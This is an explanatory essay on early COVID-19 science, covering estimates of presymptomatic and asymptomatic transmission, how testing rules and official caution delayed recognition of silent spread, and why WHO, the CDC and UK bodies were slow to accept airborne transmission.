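The best-known early estimate of presymptomatic transmission is the 44% reported by He and colleagues, who concluded that control measures should allow for "probable substantial presymptomatic transmission". Many authorities were slow to accept this conclusion. Thompson and colleagues cite a similar result from Ferretti and colleagues, who studied 40 pairs of people in which one had infected the other and estimated that between a third and a half of transmission was presymptomatic.

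Both estimates depend on models as well as observations, and He and colleagues made a mistake in their analysis. *COVID-19 infectivity profile correction* (Ashcroft, Huisman and colleagues, 2020) showed that their published curve of infectiousness over time was wrong, and that the data no longer supported the claim that infectiousness begins 2.3 days before symptoms. He and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that August. Contact tracers use the start of infectiousness to decide how many days back to look for a patient's contacts.

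Contact tracing gives more direct evidence, although it misses cases whose timing is unclear. Zhang, Muscatello and colleagues (2020), in *Role of presymptomatic transmission of COVID-19*, found that at least 15 of 100 secondary cases in Beijing caught the virus from someone who did not yet have symptoms. The earliest such contact was five days before the infector fell ill. Bender, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Asymptomatic and Presymptomatic Transmission in SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak, Germany, 2020*, followed the close contacts of 59 infected people. Contacts were most likely to catch the virus if they had met the infected person before that person's symptoms began, and none caught it from a person who never had symptoms.

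Other evidence suggests that asymptomatic people do transmit the virus, though less than others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptomatic and pre-symptomatic infection in Coronavirus Disease 2019 pandemic*, reviewed estimates that mostly put the share of infected people who never develop symptoms between 17% and 35%. Suppose that 20% of infected people never develop symptoms and are half as infectious as everyone else. They would cause about 11% of transmission. If everyone else causes 44% of their transmission before symptoms appear, θ is about 50%.

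The strongest challenge to a high θ comes from a study that measured infectious virus, *Onset and window of SARS-CoV-2 infectiousness and temporal correlation with symptom onset* (2022). Hakki, Zhou and colleagues recruited UK contacts of confirmed cases, who swabbed their own noses and throats daily and kept symptom diaries. The study caught 57 people near the start of their infections. Laboratory staff tested the swabs for the virus's genetic material and checked whether virus from them could infect cells.

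Of 38 people with a known date of onset, 24 had detectable viral genetic material before symptoms. Only 7 of 35 (20%) had infectious virus that early, and its level peaked a median of three days after symptoms began. A much smaller household study in Utah, *Characteristics and Timing of Initial Virus Shedding in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, recorded the start of shedding in two people, and in both, infectious virus appeared on the same day as new symptoms.

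Hakki and colleagues said their result contradicted modelling studies. It does make very high values of θ harder to believe, but 20% of people could account for more than 20% of transmission, because people who feel well meet more people than those who are ill in bed, and a few with many contacts can cause a large share of infections. The sample was also small. Of the 57 people, only 13 had a version of the virus from before the alpha variant, and 25 were vaccinated and had the later delta variant. How much silent transmission there was in early 2020 remains uncertain.

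### Why θ alone cannot settle the matter

Part of the difficulty is that θ, the silent share of transmission, changes with the response. When hospitals isolate sick people sooner, transmission after symptoms falls, so the silent share rises. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, 10% of transmission is silent at first. Halving the time from symptoms to hospital raises the share to 18%, even though silent spreaders infect no more people than before. A high θ mid-outbreak can therefore be a sign that isolation is working.

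The effect could have been large in early 2020. Using records of 212 patients, most of them in China, Thompson and colleagues estimated that the average time from symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days in early January to about 2 days by 22 January. On their formula, this shorter delay would raise an initial θ of 20% to about 45%. A measured value of 44% may therefore overstate how much the virus spread from people without symptoms before anyone responded. The control condition therefore requires θ from the start of an outbreak, or R and θ from the same later time.

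If the initial θ really was 20%, an R0 of 2.5 would have required isolating 75% of symptomatic cases at onset, which is difficult but no longer impossible. Missed cases and late isolation would then explain more of the failure, and silent spread less. Fraser and colleagues had allowed for delays in isolation by treating them as an increase in θ, because sick people can infect others until they are isolated, just as presymptomatic people can.

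Thompson and colleagues also calculated whether the faster hospital admissions of January 2020 could alone have brought R below 1 by 22 January. With an R0 of 2, they would have done so only if less than 27% of transmission had initially come from people with few or no symptoms. With an R0 of 3, the limit was 3%. With an R0 above 3.2, isolation at that speed would have failed even if every infection had come from someone with clear symptoms.

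## When was there evidence of silent spread, and why was it discounted?

Doctors in Munich published a report of silent spread on 30 January 2020, the same day that WHO declared an international emergency. Stronger evidence followed in February and March from a cruise ship, an Italian town and an American nursing home. WHO and several national agencies still described transmission without symptoms as unproven or rare. Testing rules in the United States and the UK also made it hard to find the cases without symptoms that would have changed the agencies' minds.

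### The Munich cluster

*Transmission of 2019-nCoV Infection from an Asymptomatic Contact in Germany* (Rothe, Schunk and colleagues, 2020) described a 33-year-old businessman who fell ill on 24 January. He had not been abroad in the previous two weeks, but on 20 and 21 January he had attended meetings near Munich with a colleague from Shanghai. She became ill on her flight home and tested positive on 26 January. Three more employees tested positive on 28 January, and two of them had met the businessman but not the visitor. The paper reported that the visitor had shown no symptoms in Germany, so she appeared to have passed on the virus during her incubation period.

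Camilla Rothe, who diagnosed the businessman, had not spoken to the visitor herself but relied on health officials' summary of a phone call. *How the world missed the silent spread of the coronavirus*, a June 2020 New York Times investigation in the Irish Times, reports that doctors at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public-health agency, held two long calls with the visitor and concluded that she had not recognised her symptoms. On 3 February the journal *Science* published an article calling Rothe's report flawed.

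Rothe's team then added a fuller timeline, which the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness summarises in *Transmission of 2019-nCoV infection from an asymptomatic contact in Germany* (2020). Around midnight on 20 January the visitor woke feeling warm but not feverish, and took a medicine containing acetaminophen (paracetamol). On the afternoon of 21 January she felt tired, which she put down to jet lag, and had slight muscle pain. She first reported feeling sick on 23 January, after arriving in Shanghai.

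The correction mattered for measuring when infectiousness begins, but it made little difference to whether isolating the sick would work, because someone who mistakes an infection for jet lag still goes to her meetings. Eric Rubin, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the report, took this view and did not print the Robert Koch Institute's letter of complaint. A rival team of Bavarian and national officials had similarly written that patients seemed to be infectious before their full symptoms developed, when they might not notice the mild ones.

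Officials elsewhere treated the correction as a refutation. Sylvie Briand, who led WHO's infectious disease preparedness work, tweeted a link to the *Science* article on 4 February, though WHO later said she had not meant it as criticism. Sweden's public health agency said there was "no evidence that people are infectious during the incubation period". A French government flyer told people that without symptoms they had no risk of being contagious. The error weakened one case report, but it didn't show that people without symptoms couldn't spread the virus. Confidence that they couldn't came largely from experience with SARS.

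PHE was more cautious but also reasoned from SARS. Hopkins (2024), who had been one of PHE's two incident directors, describes in *Witness Statement of Professor Susan Hopkins* a paper that PHE drafted on 28 January about whether people without symptoms were infectious. The paper used the mathematical relationship between silent spread and control, so PHE understood why the question was important. But PHE judged the data too weak to show that silent spread was happening on a large scale, and thought it reasonable to assume that patients carried less virus early in their illness.

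That assumption was true of SARS, but evidence against it for the new virus arrived within days. On 4 February Clemens-Martin Wendtner, who oversaw the care of the Munich patients, announced that he had found much more virus in their noses and throats than doctors had seen in SARS patients, and much earlier in the illness. His finding did not depend on anyone remembering whether they had had symptoms or just jet lag, but it received little attention because of the dispute over Rothe's report.

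Stronger evidence came in the second week of February, when virologists found that two of the Munich patients shared a distinctive mutation in their virus. The two had met only briefly, when one passed the other a saltshaker in the company cafeteria, and neither had symptoms at the time. Merle Böhmer, the Bavarian epidemiologist who led the rival team, had doubted that silent spread occurred, but this convinced her. She said she promptly told WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency. Neither agency mentioned the finding in its regular reports.

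The full investigation, published later that year by Böhmer, Buchholz and colleagues as *Investigation of a COVID-19 outbreak in Germany*, traced 16 cases to the visitor. One probably caught the virus from someone who did not yet have symptoms, and possibly five more did. Another four to nine caught it on the day the infector's symptoms began. The cluster is too small to reliably estimate θ, the silent share of transmission, but by mid-February it was good evidence that θ was above zero.

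### A ship, a town and a nursing home

To find out how many infected people have no symptoms, investigators have to test people who feel well. An early opportunity came on the *Diamond Princess*, where Japanese officials at first gave priority to people with symptoms or at high risk, then widened testing in mid-February. Mizumoto, Kagaya and colleagues (2020) compiled the daily results in *Estimating the asymptomatic proportion of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) cases*. By 13 February, 35 of the 218 people who had tested positive (16%) had no symptoms when tested. Of the next 416 who tested positive, up to 20 February, 285 (69%) had none.

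The first percentage is too low because officials had mostly tested ill people, and the second is too high because many ill people had already left the ship. Some of those without symptoms would also develop them later. After adjusting for this, Mizumoto and colleagues estimated that 17.9% of those who tested positive would never have symptoms. But they saw no clear evidence that such people could infect others.

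Emery, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *The contribution of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections to transmission on the Diamond Princess*, later estimated that 74% of infections were asymptomatic. This included undetected infections, which they estimated at just over half of the total. They attributed 69% of transmission to asymptomatic people, with an interval of 20% to 85%, and warned against applying the figure elsewhere because officials had quickly removed people with symptoms from the ship. The outbreak showed that asymptomatic infection was common, but gave only a rough idea of how much it contributed to transmission.

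The Italian town of Vo', near Padua, was a better sample of the general population. After a resident became Italy's first recorded COVID-19 death on 21 February, the authorities closed the town, and a team led from the University of Padua offered tests to all its roughly 3,200 residents. The team tested about 86% of them near the start of the two-week closure, when 2.6% tested positive, and about 72% near the end, when 1.2% did. Just over 40% of those infected had no symptoms when tested and developed none afterwards. The team also traced some infections back to people without symptoms.

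The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated an outbreak in a nursing home in King County, Washington. On 13 March, investigators tested 76 residents and found 23 infected. Thirteen of the 23 had no symptoms that day, but ten of those developed symptoms within a week. Staff who isolated only residents with symptoms would have missed more than half of those infected. The CDC published these results on 27 March, and Hopkins calls the study "very significant".

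Laboratory staff later grew live virus from residents who had no symptoms, which is stronger evidence of infectiousness than a positive test. *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (Savvides and Siegel, 2020) advised against generalising from this result because early symptoms are hard to recognise in elderly people, who may already have a chronic cough or be unable to describe how they feel.

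Official positions changed slowly over the same period. In the table, SAGE is the committee of scientists that advises the UK government in emergencies, and NERVTAG is the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses.

| Date (2020) | Body | Position on transmission without symptoms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | SAGE | Cannot be ruled out; transmission from people with mild symptoms is likely | Hopkins |
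| 24 February | PHE | Very limited evidence; assumes that people with symptoms cause the substantial majority of transmission | Hopkins |
| 27 February | WHO | "Rare but possible" | The Irish Times |
| By 2 March | CDC | Contacts of asymptomatic cases should isolate themselves for 14 days | Mizumoto and colleagues |
| 20 March | NERVTAG | Reported cases are not conclusive | Hopkins |
| End of March | CDC | Up to 25% of patients may have no symptoms; mask policy under review | The Irish Times |
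| 1 April | PHE | Some may be occurring; its scale is uncertain | Hopkins |
| 2 April | WHO | A few reports of presymptomatic transmission; no documented asymptomatic transmission | Hopkins |
| 24 April | NERVTAG | Infectiousness still uncertain, but care homes should take precautions | Hopkins |

Most of the UK statements are defensible as descriptions of uncertain evidence. In its paper of 24 February, PHE went further by turning a lack of evidence into a planning assumption about where most infections came from. Yet its contact tracing allowed for spread before symptoms, since tracers contacted people who had met a patient up to two days before the patient's symptoms began.

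### Asymptomatic, presymptomatic or unnoticed

Much of the argument was about what to call infected people who seemed well. Some were presymptomatic and others asymptomatic, and a single test cannot tell these two groups apart. Others, like the visitor to Munich, had mild symptoms but did not recognise them.

*Follow-up investigation of asymptomatic COVID-19 cases at diagnosis in Busan, Korea* shows how people who never develop symptoms can be confused with people whose symptoms went unreported or had not yet begun. It covers 98 cases from February and March 2020, ten of them apparently without symptoms at diagnosis. Two of the ten later said that they had had symptoms, and four fell ill after diagnosis. That left four who might have been truly asymptomatic, or about 4% of all the cases instead of 10%.

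WHO did not add loss of smell or taste to the official list of symptoms until 17 April, so someone whose only symptom in February was a lost sense of smell could have counted as asymptomatic. Savvides and Siegel point out that age and culture also affect what people report. An older person with a chronic illness may blame age for aching joints that a younger person would report as a symptom.

The evidence that people who never fall ill pass on the virus was weaker. *The Natural History and Transmission Potential of Asymptomatic Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* describes a presumed case of such transmission in Ho Chi Minh City, in which an asymptomatic person tested positive on 23 March and a contact tested positive two days later. Because the tests were so close together, it is hard to be sure who infected whom.

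The distinction between people who never develop symptoms and those who have not developed them yet doesn't help someone decide whether to go to work. Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead on COVID-19, ran into this problem on 8 June, when she said that asymptomatic transmission was "very rare". Doctors objected, and the next day she explained that she had been referring to a few studies of people who never develop symptoms. WHO clarified that contact tracing by member states suggested such people were much less likely to transmit the virus than those who fell ill.

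The narrower claim was reasonable, since other studies also suggested that asymptomatic people infect fewer others. But much of the public would have understood "asymptomatic" to mean anyone who felt well, including presymptomatic people, whom WHO had accepted as a source of infection in April. That June, WHO was also stating in the title of an online advertisement that people with no symptoms rarely spread the virus. It withdrew the advertisement after the New York Times asked about it.

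Contact tracing is also weak evidence that asymptomatic transmission is rare. Tracers usually start from people who have tested positive, and most testing programmes targeted people who were ill. Tracers could therefore easily miss a chain of infection that began with someone who never felt ill.

### How testing rules hid local spread

Case definitions based on travel created a similar blind spot for whole countries. Every confirmed case would have a travel link, so officials might conclude that the virus was not spreading locally.

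In a hypothetical city, 50 people caught the virus abroad and 950 caught it locally. In both groups, 40% feel ill enough to see a doctor, which makes 20 travellers and 380 others. Doctors have a perfect test but are allowed to test only travellers, so they find 20 cases, all imported.

The doctors would have found the same 20 cases if the virus had not spread locally at all, so their results give officials no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Real case definitions usually also covered contacts of known cases, which would reveal some local infections, but only those connected to a case already found.

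A few tests outside the definition would have been much more informative. Suppose 20,000 people in the city have a cough or fever and no travel history, and 380 of them have the virus. That is 1.9%. If doctors tested 200 of these people at random, they would expect 3.8 positive results, and the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 0.019)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

Two hundred tests would almost certainly reveal local spread, although they could not stop it.

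For most of February, the CDC's testing criteria required both symptoms and either recent travel to China or contact with a known case. Faulty kits worsened the shortage of tests. The CDC sent kits to state laboratories early that month, but many laboratories could not get valid results because one component gave a signal in control samples that contained no virus. For about three weeks, most testing therefore depended on the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta.

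In late February, a woman from Solano County, California, became the first known US COVID-19 patient with no relevant travel and no known contact with an infected person. She was seriously ill at UC Davis Medical Center, which said its doctors had requested a test on 19 February but the CDC had not ordered one until the 23rd because she did not meet the testing criteria. The CDC disputed the date of the request. Her positive result came back on 26 February, and the next day the CDC widened its criteria to include severely ill patients with no known source of infection.

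The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms, whatever their travel history, and these swabs could have revealed local spread sooner. Its leaders wanted to test them for the new virus, but officials objected that the laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients and that participants had not consented to this use. The researchers began testing without approval on 25 February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently. Officials had real reasons to protect patients and their consent, but the rules they applied were not written for a situation in which a research laboratory had one of the few means of detecting an epidemic.

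The official count gave little idea of the extent of silent spread. Network Science Institute's *The New York Times Special Report on COVID-19* (2020) contrasts the 88 cases reported in the United States by 1 March with an estimate of thousands of hidden infections. Researchers made that estimate later, by reconstructing the epidemic, so officials did not have it at the time. But officials could have known that their testing rules could not rule out that many infections.

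The UK did more to look outside its case definition. Between January and March, PHE set up studies that tested patients in general practice and critical care, including some who did not meet the criteria. On 28 February, the UK recorded its first known infection with no international link. PHE followed the first 381 confirmed cases in detail. About half had caught the virus abroad, and almost all of the 94 secondary cases reported contact with a confirmed case. These proportions may partly reflect who could get a test.

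On 12 March the government stopped routine community testing and reserved most tests for hospital patients. People with a new cough or a fever were told to stay at home for seven days, and usually never learned whether they had COVID-19. Contact tracers could no longer start from mild cases, and the official count became mainly a record of severe illness, which appears well after infection. Hallett blames flawed pandemic planning for the inadequate test and trace system.

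### The authorities' defence

The best argument for the testing rules is that laboratories could not test everyone. When tests are scarce, a traveller from Wuhan with a fever is much more likely to have the virus than a random person with a cough, and finding that traveller allows contact tracers to act. This justifies giving most tests, but not all, to people with a travel link, since some are needed for a small random sample to check whether the virus is spreading unseen.

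False positives were another concern. If 1% of uninfected people test positive, 200 tests in a city with no local infections would give about two false alarms. Retesting the positives would reduce the expected number to 0.02 if the errors were independent, but a faulty component can produce the same error twice.

A genuine positive result may also come from an old infection. In April 2020 most large studies of hospital staff without symptoms found that about 2% tested positive. PHE estimated that roughly three-quarters of these results came from past illness. Counting everyone who tested positive as a silent spreader would therefore have exaggerated the danger.

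The published case reports had weaknesses too. Savvides and Siegel reviewed 34 studies and found notable shortcomings in every type. Patients misremembered when their symptoms began, and investigators could rarely exclude another source of infection. As late as June, Savvides and Siegel knew of no study that had grown live virus from people without symptoms in the general population. They still considered the evidence compelling as a whole because the methods had different weaknesses.

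Some officials also worried that if isolation and tracing could not reliably contain the virus, governments might abandon both and let it spread until enough people were immune, an idea then under discussion in Sweden and Britain. Josep Jansa, a senior EU health official, said there was "no way back" from whatever the ECDC announced. These concerns were reasons for care in public statements, but they had no bearing on whether silent spread was happening. An agency that plays down a risk for such reasons is also harder to call naive, since it may have understood the risk quite well.

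Agoritsa Baka, a senior EU doctor, later said that health officials should have acknowledged silent spread and admitted that they did not know how common it was. She thought this would have warned countries that their measures might not be enough. While the argument continued, the doctors tracing the Munich cluster ordered high-risk contacts to stay at home for 14 days whether or not they felt ill, and the outbreak stopped after 16 cases. They had the advantage of a single known source and few enough contacts to follow each one.

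## Why did health authorities take so long to call the virus airborne?

Before 2020, most infection-control specialists believed that respiratory diseases spread by touch and by large droplets that land within a metre or two. Health authorities applied this belief to SARS-CoV-2 and gave it up slowly. WHO declared on 28 March 2020 that the virus was not airborne, and it did not state clearly until December 2021 that people could catch the virus by inhaling aerosols at both short and long range. The belief was about a century old, which explains why officials started with it but is a weaker explanation of why they kept it after other scientists had challenged it.

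### How droplets became the default explanation

For most of recorded history, doctors blamed epidemics on bad air. In the nineteenth century, researchers found that cholera spread through water, malaria through mosquitoes, and childbed fever on doctors' hands. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, argue that public health then became too reluctant to accept that diseases could spread through the air. Several of them had argued in 2020 that SARS-CoV-2 was airborne, so their history comes from one side of the dispute, though they did look for studies that contradicted them.

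The central figure in their account is Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, who published *The Sources and Modes of Infection* in 1910. Chapin had reduced infections in a new hospital by focusing on contact between people, and he argued that most diseases spread through touch or through spray at close range. He knew that germs could travel further. In 1905 the microbiologist M. H. Gordon had gargled with a bacterial culture and recited Shakespeare in the empty House of Commons, and colonies grew on plates more than 21 metres away. But Chapin saw no evidence that the air played an appreciable part in common diseases. He treated this lack of evidence as evidence against airborne infection, and concluded that doctors could discard it as a working hypothesis.

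Chapin argued against airborne spread partly for a practical reason. He had found that people would not learn to guard against contact as long as they blamed the air for most infections. Doctors had often blamed the air for infections with no visible source, but Chapin thought people without symptoms could be responsible, like the cook known as "Typhoid Mary", who infected 53 people in New York. He therefore used spread by people without symptoms as an argument against airborne spread, whereas in early 2020 many health agencies doubted both.

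William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, and his wife Mildred, a physician, challenged Chapin's view in the 1930s. They installed ultraviolet lamps in schools above head height, where the light could reach only germs that floated up, and measles and chickenpox infections fell greatly. Later trials in other schools gave mixed results. In hindsight, this was probably because those children also shared air for hours in places without lamps, such as school buses. At the time, critics accused the couple of trying to revive the old theory that bad air causes disease.

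William Wells, Robert Riley and Cretyl Mills finally demonstrated airborne infection with tuberculosis in 1962. For two years they piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three animals a month became infected. A control group breathed air from the same ward after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria in it, and none caught the disease. Because the animals had no contact with the patients, touch and spray could not explain the result.

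Doctors had accepted many diseases as droplet infections without any comparable test. A review by Chen and colleagues, which Jimenez and colleagues cite, found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route of transmission for any disease. Measles and chickenpox, both extremely contagious, were widely accepted as airborne only in the 1980s, after outbreaks among people who had never been in the same room as the source.

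The eradication of smallpox seemed to confirm the droplet view, because tracing, isolating and vaccinating contacts had been enough. Jimenez and colleagues argue that these measures succeeded because people with smallpox became infectious only when they had symptoms, and by then they were too sick to move around much. Isolation could therefore work whether or not the virus travelled through the air. Much of the transmission of SARS-CoV-2, by contrast, happened before people felt ill.

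The SARS epidemic of 2003 was a missed opportunity to reconsider airborne transmission. Investigators linked a large outbreak at Amoy Gardens, a Hong Kong housing estate, to air moving through a shaft and possibly between the towers. Infection-control specialists mostly concluded only that certain "aerosol-generating procedures", such as putting a tube down a patient's throat, could make a droplet disease temporarily airborne. In 2015 a prominent expert, who later sat on WHO's infection-control committee for COVID-19, wrote that there was a consensus that SARS was not airborne.

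### The wrong boundary between droplets and aerosols

In 1934 William Wells published a boundary of about 100 micrometres, or a tenth of a millimetre, between particles that reach the ground before they dry and smaller ones that dry first and can float. Yet WHO's scientific brief of July 2020 put the boundary at 5 micrometres. This was a large mistake, since a particle 100 micrometres across has 8,000 times the volume of one 5 micrometres across.

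Historians have traced the 5-micrometre cutoff for airborne particles to the 1960s, when tuberculosis was the only naturally occurring disease that specialists accepted as airborne. Tuberculosis bacteria have to reach the deepest part of the lung to cause infection, and only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres get that far. Later writers seem to have mistaken this limit for the maximum size of particles that stay in the air.

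A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. A small sphere of water falls through still air at a speed of

v = ρgd² / 18μ,

where ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the sphere's diameter and μ is the viscosity of air. Doubling the diameter makes the particle fall four times as fast. From a mouth 1.5 metres above the floor, the times are roughly as follows.

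| Diameter | Falling speed | Time to reach the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 micrometres | 0.8 mm per second | 33 minutes |
| 10 micrometres | 3 mm per second | 8 minutes |
| 30 micrometres | 27 mm per second | 55 seconds |
| 100 micrometres | 300 mm per second | 5 seconds |

Under WHO's boundary, a 10-micrometre particle counted as a droplet that would land within one or two metres. Assuming the air in a room moves at 10 centimetres per second, it would carry that particle about 50 metres in the eight minutes before it lands. Real particles also shrink as they dry, which keeps them airborne longer.

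The boundary also matters for protective equipment. People can inhale particles of up to about 100 micrometres, which follow air currents around the edges of a loose mask. A respirator, such as an N95 or FFP3, seals against the face and filters the air. A sprayed droplet, by contrast, has to be larger than about 300 micrometres to hit someone more than 60 centimetres away during conversation, according to the measurements that Jimenez and colleagues cite.

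### Why infection at close range is not proof of droplets

Chapin had treated easy infection at close range as a sign that sprayed droplets spread disease, and his successors built this assumption into their research. Alexander Langmuir, who later directed epidemiology at the CDC, worked on infections among American troops during the Second World War. In one study, the researchers reduced crowding in barracks, reasoning that more distance would reduce illness if droplets spread it but make no difference if it was airborne. Illness fell, and they took this as support for droplets.

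The mistake was to assume that aerosols spread evenly through a room at once. In fact they are most concentrated in the breath of the infected person. Suppose that person sits in a room of 100 cubic metres where the air changes three times an hour, and breathes out half a cubic metre an hour (invented but plausible figures). Ventilation then dilutes the virus in 300 cubic metres of air each hour, so once levels have settled, the breath leaving the person's mouth contains

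300 / 0.5 = 600

times as much virus per litre as the air across the room. Even after a tenfold dilution, someone close by would inhale 60 times as much as someone at the far wall.

An airborne disease will infect mainly people nearby, just as a droplet disease would. Langmuir's result would be expected under either theory, so it could not help him choose between them. Better tests would be to look for infections beyond the reach of droplets or to check whether ventilation affects transmission.

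Keeping people apart works fairly well against aerosols as well as droplets, because distance dilutes exhaled air. This partial success helped the droplet theory survive. But officials also used the theory to choose other measures, with worse results. Schools spent billions of dollars on plexiglass side barriers, which do little against aerosols and may have increased transmission, when they could have opened windows.

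### What the outbreaks and air samples of 2020 showed

On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, rehearsed together for two and a half hours. One had cold-like symptoms. County investigators, whose report the CDC published in May, counted 32 confirmed and 20 probable infections among the other 60. That is 53% to 87% of the people exposed, and two of them died.

The choir outbreak was strong evidence that the virus spread through shared air, because droplets from one singer could not easily have reached so many people. It did not rule out every other route, though. The choir members also sat close together, shared snacks, and stacked chairs, and the investigators thought that close proximity had probably contributed.

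In a standard model of airborne infection, the probability of infection is 1 − e⁻ᴰ, where D is the average dose a person inhales. If all 52 infections came from the air, D was about 2. By this model, ventilation that diluted the air tenfold would have reduced D to 0.2 and the expected number of infections to about 11.

The outbreak in a Guangzhou restaurant was smaller but easier to reconstruct. On 24 January 2020 a family who had recently arrived from Wuhan ate lunch there, and ten people from three families at neighbouring tables, including the likely source, later tested positive. Four were relatives of the likely source and could have caught the virus elsewhere, so the five cases at the other two tables were more telling. All three tables were in the path of the same air conditioner, and no other diners or staff fell ill.

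The first investigators concluded that the air conditioning had carried droplets from table to table. A second team, led by Yuguo Li, an engineer at the University of Hong Kong and later one of Jimenez's co-authors, traced the airflow with a gas and studied video from the restaurant. They saw no close contact between the families that could explain the infections, and found that the room received only about one litre of fresh air per second for each person. They concluded that aerosols had built up in the recirculating air. Li's explanation fits better, because droplets large enough to fall quickly would not have travelled with the air, but it relies on a reconstruction of a single outbreak.

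Researchers also tested whether the virus could survive outside the body. In a laboratory experiment published in March 2020, it remained infectious in artificial aerosols throughout the three-hour test. That summer, Lednicky and colleagues sampled air 2 to 4.8 metres from two COVID-19 patients in a Florida hospital room and recovered virus that could infect cells. This was well beyond the supposed range of droplets. But a study of two patients in one room could not show how often people became infected through the air.

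A failure to find live virus in the air would have meant little, because sampling can easily damage the virus. According to Jimenez and colleagues, nobody had recovered live germs from the air for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox, though all three were accepted as airborne. Yet when WHO commissioned a review of airborne transmission in 2020, the reviewers considered only evidence of live virus in the air, and none of them was an aerosol scientist.

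The evidence grew stronger as investigators documented infections between people in different rooms of quarantine hotels. Together, the studies are convincing because spray and touch could each explain them only with a different ad hoc assumption. However, many people shared a room with an infected person without catching the virus, and some specialists took this as evidence against airborne spread. Part of the explanation is that people differ enormously in how much virus they breathe out, so most may infect nobody while a few infect a large group, such as a choir.

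### When WHO and the CDC changed their positions

Most of the dates below come from Jimenez and colleagues.

| Date | Position or event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Some public-health announcements in China describe the virus as airborne |
| 28 March 2020 | WHO tweets that COVID-19 is not airborne, and calls the opposite claim misinformation |
| 6 July 2020 | A journal publishes an open letter, with the support of 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread |
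| 9 July 2020 | WHO accepts that airborne spread is possible but considers it unlikely |
| September 2020 | The CDC accepts airborne spread on its website, then removes the statement three days later |
| November 2020 | WHO recommends ventilation without explaining the change |
| 30 April 2021 | WHO states that aerosol transmission is important, but avoids the word "airborne" |
| 7 May 2021 | The CDC acknowledges that inhaling aerosols is important |
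| December 2021 | WHO states on one web page that short- and long-range airborne transmission both matter |
| April 2024 | WHO publishes new terminology for infections that spread through the air |

WHO's March 2020 statement made an exception for aerosol-generating procedures. Later studies found that breathing, talking, singing and coughing produce more aerosol than many of those procedures. The exception was a reasonable early precaution, but it also implied that staff elsewhere on a ward were safe with less protection.

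Lidia Morawska, an aerosol scientist, and Donald Milton, an expert on respiratory infection, wrote the open letter of July 2020. It asked authorities to add measures such as better ventilation to existing ones such as hand washing. WHO published its more open scientific brief three days later, but took almost ten more months to describe aerosols as important.

Neither agency publicised its changes through press conferences or major campaigns. The CDC also kept writing "respiratory droplets" when it meant particles small enough to inhale. Someone who had learned in spring 2020 to disinfect surfaces and stand two metres away could easily have missed the correction. A senior WHO official admitted in a 2021 interview that the organisation recommended ventilation because the virus could be airborne, but avoided the word.

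Some of the disagreement was about the word "airborne." To many infection-control specialists, it meant infection over a long distance, as with measles, and applying it to a virus meant requiring costly precautions such as special isolation rooms. Aerosol scientists used it for inhalation at any distance. In 2024, WHO stopped dividing infectious particles into categories by size and called them all "infectious respiratory particles." Its definition of transmission "through the air" now includes both inhaling the particles and having them land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth.

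### Who wrote the guidance for British hospitals

In the UK, what nurses and doctors wore depended on the outcome of the argument over aerosols. National guidance reserved respirators mainly for aerosol-generating procedures, so staff giving other care to COVID-19 patients generally wore surgical masks, which catch spray but do not seal against the face.

The initial guidance on preventing infection was "flawed", according to the *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's third report, on healthcare (Hallett, 2026). The people who wrote the guidance had assumed that the virus spread by contact, and had not properly considered how far it also spread through the air. Shortages made the problem worse. According to the inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026), staff sometimes worked in inadequate equipment because supplies were particularly limited at the start of the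 pandemic.

The UK Infection Prevention and Control Cell (IPC Cell), a group of specialists from the health services and public-health agencies of the four nations, wrote the UK guidance. The COVID-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA), a coalition of healthcare bodies that campaigned for better protection, says the group was not part of the planned pandemic structures. TWinFM, a trade publication, reports that the IPC Cell formed at the start of the pandemic. So the UK had to decide who should have a say in the guidance while it was deciding what the guidance should be.

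Barry Jones, CATA's chair, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that the cell consisted of specialists in infection prevention and control. In its written evidence, CATA asked why a country with so much relevant expertise had relied on so little of it to decide how to protect healthcare.

The inquiry's choice of experts reflects a divide between disciplines. Beggs (2024), a bioengineer, reported on the physics of transmission and marked the passages where his expertise was limited. For clinical matters he referred readers to a separate report, *Infection prevention and control* (Shin, Gould and Warne, 2024). A group from only one of these professions would have struggled to judge the other's evidence.

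Responsibility was also unclear. In its closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), NHS England said its structures had generally given clear lines of accountability, but it acknowledged evidence of confusion about who made decisions on the cell's work. UKHSA and the four nations' infection-control leads all had a stake in that work. An expert who wanted to change the guidance might not have known whom to persuade.

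Officials could have corrected the guidance once they knew more. Saunders Law's *Predictable harms, preventable failures* quotes Hallett's finding that they took "insufficient steps" to adapt it as knowledge of airborne transmission grew. Saunders Law represented CATA at the inquiry, so it had an interest in the finding. The Greater Manchester Hazards Centre's *The Inquiry Must Convert COVID-19 IPC Findings into Law* (2026) puts the delay at more than fifteen months. This figure comes from a campaign group, but WHO's delay was similar.

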